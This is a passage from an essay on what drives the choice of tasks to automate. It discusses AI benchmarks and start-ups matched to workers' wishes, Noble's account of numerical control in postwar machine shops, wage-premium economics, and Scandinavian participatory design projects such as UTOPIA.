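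All of these reasons predict that programming will be automated before management, so that order doesn't show which reason matters most. Bookkeeping would be a better test because it is easy to check, since the figures have to add up, but does little for AI research. Wang and colleagues find that, outside computing, business and office work are the main areas with test tasks at higher levels of complexity. This suggests that ease of checking matters more than research value, at least for published benchmarks. Many of those benchmarks come from universities, which are not developing a next model that AI research tools could speed up.

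This history is hard to reconcile with the claim, made by critics of managerial control, that developers chose tasks in order to weaken workers. Developers started with their own trade, in which people were well paid and enjoyed the work. Their employers may have been glad to depend less on expensive programmers, but programmers built many of the tools and used them willingly.

### Which tasks start-ups choose

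Start-ups give a more direct view of commercial aims, because each has to say whom its product is for. In April 2025, Shao and colleagues collected descriptions of 5,156 companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young technology firms. They used a language model to pick out 1,723 that work on AI and match them to the tasks in WORKBank, the survey of what workers want to hand over. One company could match several tasks.

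Of these matches, 41.0% fell on tasks that workers on average did not want automated. Whether this shows hostility to workers' wishes depends on how common such tasks are, and they make up 44.2% of all tasks in WORKBank.

| If start-ups had | Share of matches on unwanted tasks |
|---|---|
| Twice as many companies per unwanted task as per wanted task | 61% |
| The same number per task | 44% |
| Half as many companies per unwanted task | 28% |
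| **What Shao and colleagues found** | **41%** |

The actual figure is close to what we would expect if start-ups ignored workers' wishes. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of companies per task between the four zones of their map, which groups tasks by what workers want and what AI can do. Start-ups seem to choose tasks for other reasons. The five occupations with the most matches are all in software and business analysis, which are familiar to the founders of technology firms.

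Indifference to workers' wishes is also easy to explain, because the founders had no such survey when they started. They would have learned what workers wanted only from customers, who are usually employers.

Two features of the method weaken the evidence. The language model matched a company to a task only if the people doing that task were among the product's intended users. It might therefore have missed products that employers buy to replace those people, where hostility would be most likely to show. The survey's ratings are also noisy. After Shao and colleagues allowed for differences between respondents, only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings came from differences between tasks. Errors in sorting tasks into wanted and unwanted would blur any real difference in how many companies serve each group.

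The same researchers matched 1,222 research papers about AI agents to the tasks. The papers were more concentrated on tasks that workers want automated and AI can't yet do, which is encouraging for advocates of meaningful work. But 1,169 of the papers matched a single task, in which computer scientists apply theory to create new technology. Almost any paper about AI fits that description, so the match is weak evidence of whom the research will help.

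### A test that starts from workers' wishes

JobBench is the clearest attempt to choose targets differently. Li and colleagues, who built it, object that existing benchmarks measure only which economically valuable things AI can produce without people.

They took the occupations in WORKBank with an average desire for automation above 3 on the five-point scale and ranked them by total wages, which gave 35 occupations. Within each, they kept duties that workers wanted to hand over and that could be presented digitally and evaluated in a test. This produced 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set.

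Li and colleagues use workers' wishes to decide which occupations qualify, then rank those occupations by total wages. If clerks rate their desire for automation at 4.2 and financial managers rate theirs at 3.1, both groups qualify, but the managers rank higher if they earn more in total. Ranking by wages also treats two groups that each earn $10 billion as equal, even if one has 100,000 people earning $100,000 each and the other has 250,000 people earning $40,000 each. A useful tool would relieve two and a half times as many people in the second group. Li and colleagues could have used the same data to rank occupations by the number of workers who want help.

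JobBench is also limited to work that can be checked. Each task has an average of 36 pass-or-fail criteria, and Li and colleagues required every criterion to rest on something a grader can verify. They also tested each task on several AI agents and kept it only if the agents, taken together, met more than 90% of its criteria. This removes poorly written tasks, but it probably also removes some that workers badly want help with and that no AI can yet do.

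| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | JobBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First selection | Sectors above 5% of GDP | Categories of freelance work | Occupations whose workers favour automation |
| Ranking | Total wages | None | Total wages |
| What makes a task checkable | Experts can compare finished files | Judges can view the result on the spot | Pass-or-fail criteria |
| Value of a task | Hours times median wage | What the freelancer charged | Not priced |

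In Li and colleagues' May 2026 results, the best system, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 45.9% of the available marks on the harder set, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 42.7%. Stronger models have come out since, including the one that nearly doubled the best score on the Remote Labor Index. Opus 4.7 scored about the same on management tasks (38.8%) as on computing and mathematics tasks (39.2%). Developers' long focus on programming therefore gave it no visible advantage in computing and mathematics, though the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

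Li and colleagues describe their aim as "Enhancement, not replacement", but their test, JobBench, doesn't distinguish between the two because it scores the AI's work with no person involved. An AI that reconciles several years of water-quality records for the reporter automates a task she dreads. JobBench can point developers towards products that workers would welcome more, but the publisher still decides what happens to the time she saves.

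### Housework and the people who forecast it

Wage-based benchmarks miss unpaid work, so estimates of what machines could do there depend more on experts' forecasts, and experts know some kinds of work much better than others. Even on paid work, the AI experts who rated tasks for WORKBank agreed with each other only moderately.

Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (*The future(s) of unpaid work*, 2023) studied how experts' backgrounds affect their forecasts of automation. They asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how far machines could take over 17 kinds of housework and care. On average, the experts expected that machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on a task within ten years. Male experts in Japan were notably more pessimistic, which the researchers connect with the unequal division of housework between men and women there.

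The study divided 65 people by country and sex, so each group is small, and it can't show that doing more housework would have changed anyone's answer. But if the researchers are right, the forecasts partly reflect who does the housework in the forecasters' homes. A developer who believes that machines can't do a kind of work has little reason to try to automate it, and because housework is unpaid, the labor that automation could have saved wouldn't appear on any payroll.

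## What firms choose by: cost, control or wage premiums

Firms decide which tools to buy, whatever the developers intended. A firm would usually buy the same tool whether it wanted to cut costs or control its workers, so the two motives are easier to tell apart in cases where a firm turned down a cheaper tool that left its workers in charge. The historian David Noble thought he had found such a case in American machine shops after the Second World War.

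### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Shops mostly use them for small batches, so a machine that made only one part would stand idle for much of the year. Engineers therefore wanted a machine that took its instructions from a tape, so that a shop could switch parts by switching tapes. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) explains that developing the controls was much easier than getting a machinist's knowledge onto the tape, since the controls extended wartime technology for aiming guns.

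In 1946 and 1947, General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed a way to automate machine tools that they called record-playback. A machinist made one part while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. When someone played the tape back, the machine repeated those movements to make another.

John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, came up with the idea of numerical control, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it. A programmer starts from the blueprint, describes the part mathematically and works out the path the cutting tool must follow. The programmer then breaks the path into hundreds or thousands of small steps and records each one on tape in a numerical code. MIT demonstrated its first machine in 1952.

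In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble compares numerical control to the Jacquard loom, whose users drew a pattern on squared paper and punched it into cards. He compares record-playback to the player piano, whose later rolls captured a pianist's performance.

| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instructions | A machinist's recorded movements | A programmer's calculations |
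| Where someone makes the tape | At the machine | In an office |
| Main source of money | GE and small firms | The US Air Force |
| Hardest shapes it could cut | Those a machinist could cut | Those needing movement along five axes |
| What a small shop would need | A good machinist | A programmer and the use of a large computer |

GE's engineers promoted record-playback as a way to spread the skill of a few outstanding machinists over many machines, which lower-paid operators could then run. But a shop would still need one of those machinists whenever it wanted to make a new part, and that would give them some bargaining power. Experts whose recorded work trains an AI system have less bargaining power, because the system can often handle cases that nobody recorded.

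### What the Air Force paid for

The Air Force wanted faster aircraft, whose wings and engine blades had shapes that were slow and expensive to cut. Between 1949 and 1959, the military spent at least $62 million developing numerical control and getting firms to use it. Until 1953, only one machine tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, was interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force switched its orders for machine tools from an older copying method to numerical control. It then paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 machines in contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them.

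Builders now competed to meet the Air Force's specifications and had little reason to make a cheap machine. The programs became more expensive too. The Air Force backed a programming language called APT, which could direct a tool along five axes but needed a large computer and mathematically trained programmers. Several aircraft companies already had simpler working languages, but senior managers who wanted Air Force contracts made their staff switch to APT. Noble says this held back simpler languages for a decade and shut small shops out of government work.

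A rich customer with unusual needs could explain why numerical control won, even if managers' wish for control played no part. Britain offers a rough check, because its managers also dealt with unions but it had no comparable programme to create a market. *Continuous Path* (Hamilton, 1997) describes four British projects from the mid-1950s to build automatic controllers for machine tools. The expected buyers failed to appear, and the firms abandoned all four. If the wish to control machinists had been enough to sell the technology, some of those buyers should have appeared. Hamilton mainly blames conservative machine tool makers, though, so the lack of subsidy may be only part of the reason.

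The American machines also cost more than they had to. Albert Thomas, an inventor in Tennessee, designed a numerical control system whose motors were accurate enough to work without feedback circuits. American firms kept to the Air Force and MIT approach, while 90% of Japanese machines were the simpler kind by 1972. Simpler motors don't make a machine harder for managers to control, so the extra expense is evidence of the military's influence on design and very little evidence that managers wanted to control machinists.

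### Why buyers turned down record-playback

GE demonstrated record-playback in 1947 to machine tool builders, the trade press and people from the Air Force and the aircraft industry. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, as good as the copying machines then on sale, but few visitors were interested. An engineer from a leading machine tool company summed up the objection as "Do what I say, not what I do".

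Noble takes that remark as a complaint that a tape of a machinist's movements can't do anything the machinist couldn't, and that it leaves the machinist, rather than the manager, to decide how the machine runs.

He has good evidence that managers cared about who controlled the work. Earl Troup, who worked on applications for the technology at GE, recalled that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, cuts and output. Numerical control moved all this to management, and Troup asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" Bethlehem Steel had complained to GE that operators who ground steel rolls would finish only a set number a day, perhaps eight, whatever managers wanted. GE designed an automatic grinder that took that decision away from the operators.

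Noble also points to a strike that began at GE's plants across the country in January 1946, shortly before the company's engineers started work on record-playback in Schenectady, New York, where machinists led the union. In March, GE gave in and raised pay by 18.5 cents an hour. The engineers did not tell the union about their project. The strike may well explain why GE wanted machines that needed fewer machinists, but it can't explain why the company gave up record-playback, which it developed after the strike.

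The buyers had technical reasons as well:

- The equipment made small errors both when it recorded and when it played back, so the errors added up.
- Early versions lost their timing when someone stopped and restarted the recording.
- The system had about 200 electronic tubes, which some visitors thought too complicated for a shop floor.
- GE gave its demonstrations on a lathe that moved in two dimensions, and visitors doubted that the system could manage three.

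Lowell Holmes, the engineer in charge, thought most of these faults could be fixed, but he ran out of money. He later said that the lack of a complete working system had put many people off.

Noble concedes that record-playback could not do the Air Force's four- and five-axis work. He argues that it suited the rest of the industry, because machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking jobs. If he is right, an ordinary shop's choice between both systems at their real prices would have been revealing, but ordinary shops never got that choice. GE sold its controls only to machine tool builders, who tended to resist anything that made their designs obsolete. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, believed that the shops would have wanted record-playback but never heard of it.

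Thomas Edwards, an engineer with long experience of metalworking and the Air Force's first supervisor of the MIT project, compared the two methods and preferred recording. In 1951 he argued that it was likely to be much cheaper, because a shop could make the tape while cutting the first part and would not need a fast computer. William Pease, who directed the project at MIT, replied that nobody had properly studied how to prepare numerical tapes. By then the Air Force had taken over the funding of Whirlwind, MIT's digital computer, and was committed to digital methods. Edwards lost the argument, and although Giddings and Lewis bought a record-playback control from GE for an aircraft plant, it switched to a form of numerical control before regular production began.

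The episode with Edwards suggests that the more expensive method won, at least for work that both methods could do. But the people who beat him were researchers looking for uses for digital computers, not factory managers tired of arguing with machinists. Noble thinks the two groups had more in common than they knew, since engineers who treat human judgment as "human error" have absorbed their employers' distrust of workers. He may be right, but an engineer who simply loved computers would have made the same choice. We can't tell which motive mattered from Noble's interviews, since many of the people he spoke to were recalling events from some thirty years earlier.

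He also refuses to treat control as just another way of cutting costs. He argues that a machine that stops workers from slowing down and a gun in the hands of a strike-breaker could have the same effect on the balance sheet. This is a good reason to care about the difference, but it also means that a firm's profits can't show which motive it had.

### What happened on the shop floor

Numerical control gave managers much less control than they had hoped. They expected to use the length of the tape to work out how long a job should take, but the machines needed constant attention. Drills wandered, cutting tools wore down, and a casting that was flat in the clamp sprang out of shape when an operator released it. Some firms put unskilled people on the machines but soon changed their minds, because a crash could wreck very expensive equipment.

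Operators also found new ways to set their own pace. Each machine had a dial for adjusting its speed, and in many shops operators kept it at 70% or 80% of the programmer's intended speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%. Others locked the dials, and then could not get good parts because the operators could no longer correct for problems.

Noble's closest example of a firm knowingly giving up output to keep control is GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, in the late 1970s. Newer machines had small computers that let people change a program on the spot, but GE did not allow its operators to do so and often locked the controls. If a program failed at night, when no programmers were in, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. A Norwegian arms factory had the same types of machine and let its operators edit the programs, so GE's rule was not technically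 necessary.

According to Noble, GE's managers feared losing control of the shop floor and upsetting their system of job grades and wages. Suppose locking the controls idles one machine for eight hours a week, at a cost of $50 an hour, or $400. If operators who edit programs belong in a higher grade, and the plant has 20 of them working 40 hours a week, an extra $1 an hour would cost it $800. Locking the controls would then save the plant $400 a week. Noble gives no such figures for Lynn, so his account doesn't show whether GE lost money to keep control or saved on wages.

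### Small shops and the machinist

Reviewers disagreed about Noble's book. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, quotes the journalist James Fallows, who called the book "detailed, gripping, and convincing". The labour historian David Brody attacked it as dogmatic and saw a gap between what the military wanted and what companies wanted. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of technology, admired the research but thought Noble had neglected economic explanations.

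B. Kuttner, the president of a tool and die company in Michigan, responded to Fallows's review in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in December 1984. He wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make parts to order. Nine in ten of these shops had fewer than 50 employees. They bought the machines because they needed batches of between 50 and 2,000 parts, too few to justify a special machine and too many to make by hand. Kuttner had never seen a shop switch to them successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. He thought machinists gained skill because they now planned the cutting as well as doing it.

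Fallows replied that Kuttner's figure did not fit any he had seen. In a 1983 survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines, but they also had 60% of all machine tools. By then, numerically controlled machines made up about the same share of tools in large plants as in smaller ones. Fallows agreed that Kuttner's description might become more typical as prices fell and small shops bought more. He also said that Noble was least persuasive when implying that automation almost inevitably deskills people.

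Noble and Kuttner disagree less than this exchange suggests. In his 1979 essay, Noble had already written that deskilling mostly hadn't happened as managers expected, for much the reason Kuttner gives. They differ over why firms bought the machines, but each could be right about the firms he knew. Noble studied aircraft companies and GE in the 1950s, when the Air Force was paying. Kuttner was describing small firms that spent their own money in the 1980s, when the machines were far cheaper.

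*New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (Kelley, 1990) used a broader survey, conducted in 1986 and 1987, of production managers at a random sample of large and small manufacturing plants in 21 industries. It compared plants that gave programming work to blue-collar workers with plants that didn't. Neither the technology nor the market for the product was enough to explain the difference. Workers had the best chance to take on programming in small plants belonging to small firms.

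Cost explains part of this pattern. A shop that needs ten hours of programming a week can't keep a full-time programmer busy, so it saves money by training a machinist. But Kelley found that small plants gave machinists more of this work even when she allowed for technical and economic conditions. Large organisations seem to have other reasons for separating planning from doing, which may include control, habit or the convenience of a programming department. We can't tell from her survey why managers at firms with similar machines made different choices.

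### Asking managers for their reasons

To learn why firms automate, Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why their operators did not write programs, even though much of the programming was simple. They said operators couldn't choose cutting speeds, and he pointed out that the same people did this on ordinary machines. They then said operators couldn't understand the programming language, and he answered that operators often read the tapes to see what was coming. Finally one of the managers said, "We don't want them to."

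When surveys ask managers why they automate, even sincere answers can be hard to interpret. A manager who replaces a well-paid union member will say that the firm wanted lower labour costs, whether it was after the wage or the union. One who says that the firm wanted better quality may mean that the machine does finer work, or that the firm no longer depends on an operator's judgment. Surveys help separate firms that expect to save money from firms that expect to make something better, but they are much less useful for detecting a wish for control, because few managers will volunteer it and few questionnaires offer it as an option.

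Companies' own calculations have a similar weakness, because an engineer must show that a machine will pay for itself, and the people who want the machine usually write the forecast. One department's savings may also raise another's costs, as when spending on machinists' wages falls but spending on programmers rises. Noble told Shorrock and Selvaggio (1984), in *Automation Madness*, that firms very rarely check afterwards whether a machine was worth buying.

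He also mentioned a study of metalworking which found that direct labour made up about 10% of production costs but 80% of engineering effort went into reducing it. He took this as a sign that firms wanted something other than savings. The finding is suggestive, but engineers should work where they can make the biggest difference, which may not be where costs are highest. Steel is also a large cost, for example, but engineers may have no good way to use less of it.

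Defenders of market prices would answer that competition corrects bad forecasts. Noble offers some evidence for this, saying that numerous firms went bankrupt after believing salesmen's claims about numerical control. Aircraft companies survived similar mistakes because the government covered their costs. Competition may therefore discipline a small shop that pays too much for control but have little effect on a large contractor.

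### Wages above the next best job

Instead of relying on managers' stated reasons, economists can look at whose pay falls when firms automate. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) does this for workers who earn a wage premium, or rent, which is pay above what they could get in their next best job. A firm may pay this premium because a union won it, or to discourage workers from leaving or slacking.

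Suppose two plants employ equally good machinists, who could all earn $20 an hour elsewhere. One plant pays $20. The other has a strong union and pays $30. A supplier offers both plants a machine that can do a machinist's work, and anyone it replaces finds another job at $20.

| Cost of an hour's work by machine | Saving at the $30 plant | Saving at the $20 plant | Gain to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
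| $26 | $4 | −$6 | −$6 |
| $18 | $12 | $2 | $2 |
| $10 | $20 | $10 | $10 |

In every row, the economy gains what the $20 plant saves, because the machinist's time is worth $20 in other work. The $30 plant saves $10 more, and the machinist loses that $10 in pay.

If the machine costs $26, only the $30 plant buys it, and the economy loses, as in the earlier example of the publisher and the $27 machine. If it costs $18, both plants gain by buying it, but the $30 plant saves $12, six times as much as the other. The $30 plant will probably buy first, and the supplier has more reason to design the machine for plants like it. Of the $12 saving, $10 is the premium the machinist loses, so the loss to workers offsets 83% of the saving.

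The theory also predicts that, among workers with the same skills, the best paid will lose most from automation, and researchers can check this. Before automation, equally skilled machinists earned either $20 or $30. Once the $30 jobs have gone, they all earn $20, so their average pay falls and the gap between them closes. The $20 may fall as well if displaced machinists crowd into the remaining jobs. If automation only reduced demand for machinists, their wages would also fall, but there would be no particular reason for the best paid to lose most.

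Acemoglu and Restrepo find that, in American data from 1980 to 2016, pay differences narrowed within groups of workers whose jobs were exposed to automation, and they estimate that these workers lost sizeable wage premiums. Using a model that includes the indirect effects on other workers' wages, they attribute 52% of the increase in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation. Lost premiums account for a fifth of that, or about ten percentage points. The inefficiency of automating jobs to avoid paying premiums cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains that automation would otherwise have brought.

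The productivity estimate is more striking but easier to doubt, because it depends on knowing how much of a person's pay is a premium. A machinist who earns $30 while similar people earn $20 may be better at the job in a way the data don't record. If the machine replaced that extra ability, pay at the top would fall in the same way, but the firm's saving would be real and the waste would be smaller than the estimated 60–90%.

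Even if the estimates are right, they are weak evidence of firms' motives, because replacing workers who earn a premium both saves money and weakens people who had won some power. Defenders of market prices can still claim that firms choose by cost. But whatever the motive, they can't claim that firms' costs measure what the work costs society, at least where premiums are large.

### High wages, strikes and scarce workers

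If cost drives automation, firms should automate more when wages rise, as car companies did. According to a 1985 essay in The New York Review of Books, the wage bill at General Motors rose by 240% between 1970 and 1980, while the cost of running a robot stayed at $5 or $6 an hour. The United States had about 200 industrial robots in 1970 and about 8,000 by 1982, some 40% of them in car plants. Prices roughly doubled over the decade, so inflation explains part of the rise in the wage bill, but robots still became cheaper compared with people.

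The way firms used the robots also fits the cost explanation. In the early 1980s, a robot at General Motors eliminated 1.7 jobs on average but 2.7 in plants that ran around the clock, where the company got more work for the same purchase price. Technical limits also affected what firms could automate. Spot welding was the most common use, partly because a robot that only moves from point to point doesn't need to sense anything.

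General Motors used its first robots for die casting, a job that involved pouring molten metal and pulling out red-hot parts. Advocates of meaningful work would have chosen much the same job to automate. The company also had practical reasons, because robots could withstand the heat and, unlike workers, could not file grievances.

But car workers had high wages, strong unions and probably large wage premiums, so a rise in their pay would push a firm towards robots whether it cared about cost, control or premiums. We can't separate these motives in Noble's aircraft companies either. Many of them had serious strikes after the war, but the Air Force was also paying for their machines.

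Failed projects don't clearly show whether a firm automated to gain control or to save money. Caterpillar, the tractor maker, bought an automated manufacturing system in 1971 and spent four years getting it to work. For several years after that, it was out of order 60–80% of the time. Harley Shaiken, a former machinist who studied automation at MIT, believes that managers buy such systems because they want to do without workers "at almost any price". But managers who wanted only to save money would have bought the same system if they were too optimistic about it. Keeping it afterwards doesn't prove much either, since the money was already spent and a half-working machine may be cheaper than starting again.

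Managers often say that they automate because they can't find skilled people, which is also a cost argument, since scarce workers are expensive or unavailable. Noble accepts that the Air Force's new demands made machinists scarce, but he points out that firms could have paid more and trained more. Many had instead shortened or abolished their apprenticeships, and he concludes that they created the shortage to go with the machines. He doesn't show that firms planned this, but a shortage can develop without a plan. A newspaper that gives all its beginners' work to software may be unable to hire an experienced reporter ten years later, which would give it a genuine reason to buy more software.

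## What happened when workers helped design the technology

American machinists had no part in designing numerical control. In Norway, Sweden and Denmark during the 1970s and 1980s, unions learned how computer systems worked and tried to design some of their own. Their approach grew into participatory design, in which the people who will work with a technology help design it as partners, not just as test users.

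*User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) lists three reasons Scandinavian researchers had given by 1977 for involving users. Workers know things about the job that designers don't, people who take part have more realistic expectations and resist less, and members of an organisation have a right to share in decisions that affect their work. Researchers can measure whether participation improves a tool and whether it makes people readier to use it. Although they can't measure a right, they could find out whether firms automate different tasks when workers exercise it.

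### The Iron and Metal Workers' Union

The Norwegian mathematician Kristen Nygaard developed SIMULA, the first object-oriented programming language, with his colleague Ole-Johan Dahl. According to *In Memory of Kristen Nygaard* (Bratteteig, Hannemyr and Kaasboll, 2003), he realised while using it to solve problems for companies that employers were getting the benefits and workers might suffer. In 1970 the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest in Norway, engaged him to study computers from the workers' side.

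The project ran from January 1971 until 1973. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, describe it as the first major research project in Norway that a union conducted without employers. Because research reports often go unused, the researchers counted as results only the actions that the union and its branches took, with the project's support, to gain influence over information and control at work.

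In one case, workers complained that their employer wanted more and more weekend overtime, which they would rather have done on weekdays. Nobody knew why the employer wanted this until the researchers found that the firm's imported production control system ended each planning period on a Monday, so work that piled up during the week had to be finished over the weekend. The union got the deadline moved to Thursday.

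The workers knew about the problem and the researchers knew where to look for its cause, so they needed each other to solve it. The computer still planned production afterwards, so the union had improved the system without changing its task.

### What the data agreements gave

The project also led to the first local "data agreement" between a union and an employer. It gave the union the right to information about computer systems that would affect its members' working conditions, and to take part in developing and introducing them. The national federations of unions and employers used it as a template for a general agreement.

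The *Basic Agreement of 1978* between the federations LO and N.A.F. refers to shop stewards whom workers elect under the general agreement on computer systems. It requires firms to discuss with their stewards what personal information the firms may record about staff and how they may use it. Management must also discuss important changes in techniques and methods with the stewards, normally at least once a month.

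These rights lasted, and LO and NHO's *The Basic Agreement of 1994* (1994) still lists a general agreement on computer-based systems. Norway's working environment law gives workers similar rights. Bratteteig and colleagues say that the first local agreement inspired that law, and University of Oslo's *Participatory Design* (2022) teaches students the same, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig credit earlier projects that unions and employers ran together. Both probably influenced the law.

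Being informed and being consulted are the lowest levels of participation, however. The 1978 agreement also bans strikes while a collective agreement is in force, so stewards who lose an argument about a computer system can't call a strike over it. Danish employers similarly had to notify workers of new technology and hear their response, but could then introduce whatever they chose within the law and the collective agreement (Kraft and Bansler 1992, *The Collective Resource Approach*).

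### UTOPIA

DEMOS in Sweden and DUE in Denmark followed the Norwegian project. They taught unions how to negotiate over computers, but the researchers also learned that negotiation achieved little when every system on the market left workers the same kind of job.

The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union therefore joined researchers in 1981 to design an alternative for newspapers. They called the project UTOPIA, a Swedish acronym for training, technology and products from the viewpoint of skilled workers. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, reports that about 15 people took part, including computer scientists, work-efficiency experts and representatives of unions with some 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled members. Two Swedish public bodies provided most of the money.

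The group worked on image processing and page make-up, the arranging of text and pictures on a page. They began with the formal diagrams system designers normally use, but the printers found these too abstract to comment on, so the designers built mock-ups. A paper box stood in for the laser printer and another for the mouse, and large drawings, later slides, showed what would appear on the screen. The printers could act out making up a page and show where the design got in the way, without having to put their skill into words.

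Kyng (1996) points out in *Users and computers* that mock-ups are also cheap, and that everyone already knows how to use paper and scissors. Kyng was one of the UTOPIA researchers. He and his colleague Pelle Ehn developed the idea that a computer should be like a craftsman's tool, which takes skill to use and stays under the user's control.

In 1983 the UTOPIA group published its requirements for newspaper systems, and unions used them in bargaining. Liber, a state-owned Swedish publishing company, was spending about $10 million on a system for processing text and images and agreed to base it on the group's work. The first installation was at Aftonbladet, a Swedish Social Democratic newspaper, where the group was supposed to help decide how people would work with the system.

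Aftonbladet's management refused to adopt the new way of organising work, and the journalists' union opposed it too. Kraft and Bansler say the newspaper bought the technology anyway. According to Bjerknes and Bratteteig, a few newspapers tested a pilot version, but Liber ran short of capital before finishing the product, and nobody used the system regularly. Whichever account of Aftonbladet is right, the system failed commercially. Kyng writes that the strategy of offering workplaces a better alternative "basically failed in the implementation phase".

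The shortage of capital is weak evidence about participation, because products designed without workers run out of money too. The refusal at Aftonbladet is stronger evidence. The graphic workers could decide what the software should do but not how a newspaper would use it, even though a state-owned supplier and a newspaper close to the labour movement gave them about as friendly a setting as they could hope for.

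The project had some influence despite this. Kyng says that the graphic unions printed 70,000 copies of its final report, and that the Nordic employers' association thought UTOPIA had served the unions so well that it copied the project to make its own members less dependent on vendors. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupation much more than those in Britain and the United States. But Swedish unions were also much stronger, which could explain the difference even if UTOPIA had no effect.

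### Who was missing from the laboratory

The graphic workers were designing a system that other people would also have to work with. At many newspapers, women employed as perforator typists retyped what journalists had written on typewriters. Once journalists had computers, nobody would need to retype their text. Two other researchers proposed that the typists take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig find little sign of that idea in the work agreements that UTOPIA approved. They think the project continued a long history of print unions defending craftsmen at the expense of women and unskilled men, a history Cockburn had described among the London compositors.

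The graphic workers wanted page make-up to remain skilled work for people, and they designed the system accordingly. Their design is the clearest sign in any of these projects that participation can affect which tasks people keep, and typists might have designed a different system.

Nygaard next started Florence, a project on computer systems for nurses, which ran from 1984 to 1987. The researchers also brought in doctors and nursing assistants, because they found they couldn't design for a hospital ward from one profession's point of view. The system stayed in use after the project ended. It would have been more useful if it had been connected to the hospital's other systems, but the nurses had no say over systems outside their wards.

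| | Iron and Metal project | UTOPIA | Florence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who took part** | Union members and researchers | Graphic workers and researchers | Nurses, doctors, nursing assistants and researchers |
| **What they could decide** | What the union would demand | What the software should do | What the software should do on their wards |
| **What they produced** | Textbooks, courses and the first data agreement | Requirements, mock-ups and a pilot system | Two prototypes and a pilot system |
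| **What lasted** | Rights to information and consultation | Methods of design | The pilot system, for a time |

### How much changed in ordinary workplaces

Kraft and Bansler concluded in 1992 that efforts to involve workers in designing technology had little effect on daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces. They relied partly on Danish researchers who had studied local unions that tried this. The unions lacked the time and knowledge to carry it out, and the effort often depended on one or two enthusiasts. Workers tended to join in after management had made the important decisions. Some unions cared more about winning members from rival unions than about how firms used the technology.

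They also blamed the Scandinavian system of industrial relations. It gave workers seats on technology committees, but the national unions' influence depended on close cooperation with employers. Local unions that designed their own alternatives threatened this relationship, so national leaders had a reason not to use those seats too boldly.

According to his critics, Kyng (1994) replied in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* that the approach had developed since its early years and that its researchers had always known its limits. Bansler and Kraft (1994), in *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order*, agreed that it had changed, but thought it had changed for the worse, from helping workers challenge management to helping designers cooperate with users. They wrote that better tools for a few privileged workers were worthwhile, but did not affect the pace of work or decide "whether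 there will be any work at all, and for whom".

They also corrected their earlier claim that unions and employers had funded the early projects, when the money had come from governments. But the Danish council that paid for DUE had been reluctant to fund a project with unions. Kyng told Bansler in 1985 that the council agreed only after union officials let it know that its members would be replaced if it refused.

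Kyng's own list of achievements includes new technology agreements and a change in how unions thought. Around 1970, unions saw technology as a matter with one best solution and left it to management. Later they treated it as a possible source of conflict, like wages. For 13 years, 300 to 500 Danes a year also took a week-long course on local union work with computers, for a total of 3,900 to 6,500 people. That was fewer than one in 200 of the Danish union federation's 1.4 million members, though a trained steward could have helped many colleagues.

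The two sides mostly disagree about whether to count what unions had become able to do, as Kyng does, or what had changed on the shop floor, as Kraft and Bansler do. Comparing similar workplaces with and without trained stewards would have settled the question, but nobody did this. Kyng does concede that independent activities under workers' control had almost vanished from participatory design by the mid-1990s, when most projects involved users in systems that managers had already decided to build.

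### Whether people accept the change

The evidence on uptake is better because researchers have run experiments on it. Coch and French (1948), in *Overcoming Resistance to Change*, studied a pyjama factory in Virginia that paid piece rates and had a standard pace of 60 units an hour. When the company changed workers' jobs, only 38% got back to that pace, and the rest stayed below it or quit. The factory already paid a bonus to make up for earnings lost during relearning, so the temporary loss of pay can't have been the whole explanation.

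They introduced the next changes in three different ways.

| How the workers took part | People | Output afterwards | Quit within 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers explained the new job and piece rate | 18 | About 50 units an hour | 17% |
| Workers chose representatives to help design the job and set the rate | 13 | 61 units an hour after two weeks | None |
| Everyone helped design the job and set the rate | 15, in two groups | About 14% above the old level | None |

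The groups were small, and the 17% who resigned from the group of 18 were only three people. The groups also did different jobs, such as pressing, folding and inspecting. But Coch and French later moved the remaining workers from the group of 18 to another new job, this time with full participation, and the workers recovered quickly. This makes it less likely that the group simply contained difficult people.

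Managers had already decided to make the pyjamas more cheaply before the workers helped to work out how. The workers also helped to set their own piece rate, so we can't tell whether they responded to having a say in the job or to trusting the rate. The group that had no say filed grievances about its rate, though the rate turned out to be slightly generous.

French, Israel and Ås (1960) repeated the Virginia experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory. In *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory*, they found that groups that took part in decisions produced no more than groups that did not. The decisions open to them had little to do with output. Participation improved attitudes mainly among workers who thought it legitimate for them to have that kind of say. Norwegian workers already had strong unions, so taking part in decisions may have added less than it did in Virginia.

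A more recent experiment suggests that workers' pay can matter more than whether they have a say in the design. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*) invented a die that wastes less material when cutters stamp out panels for footballs. They gave it to a random selection of manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Nearly all the firms stood to gain, but after 15 months few were using it.

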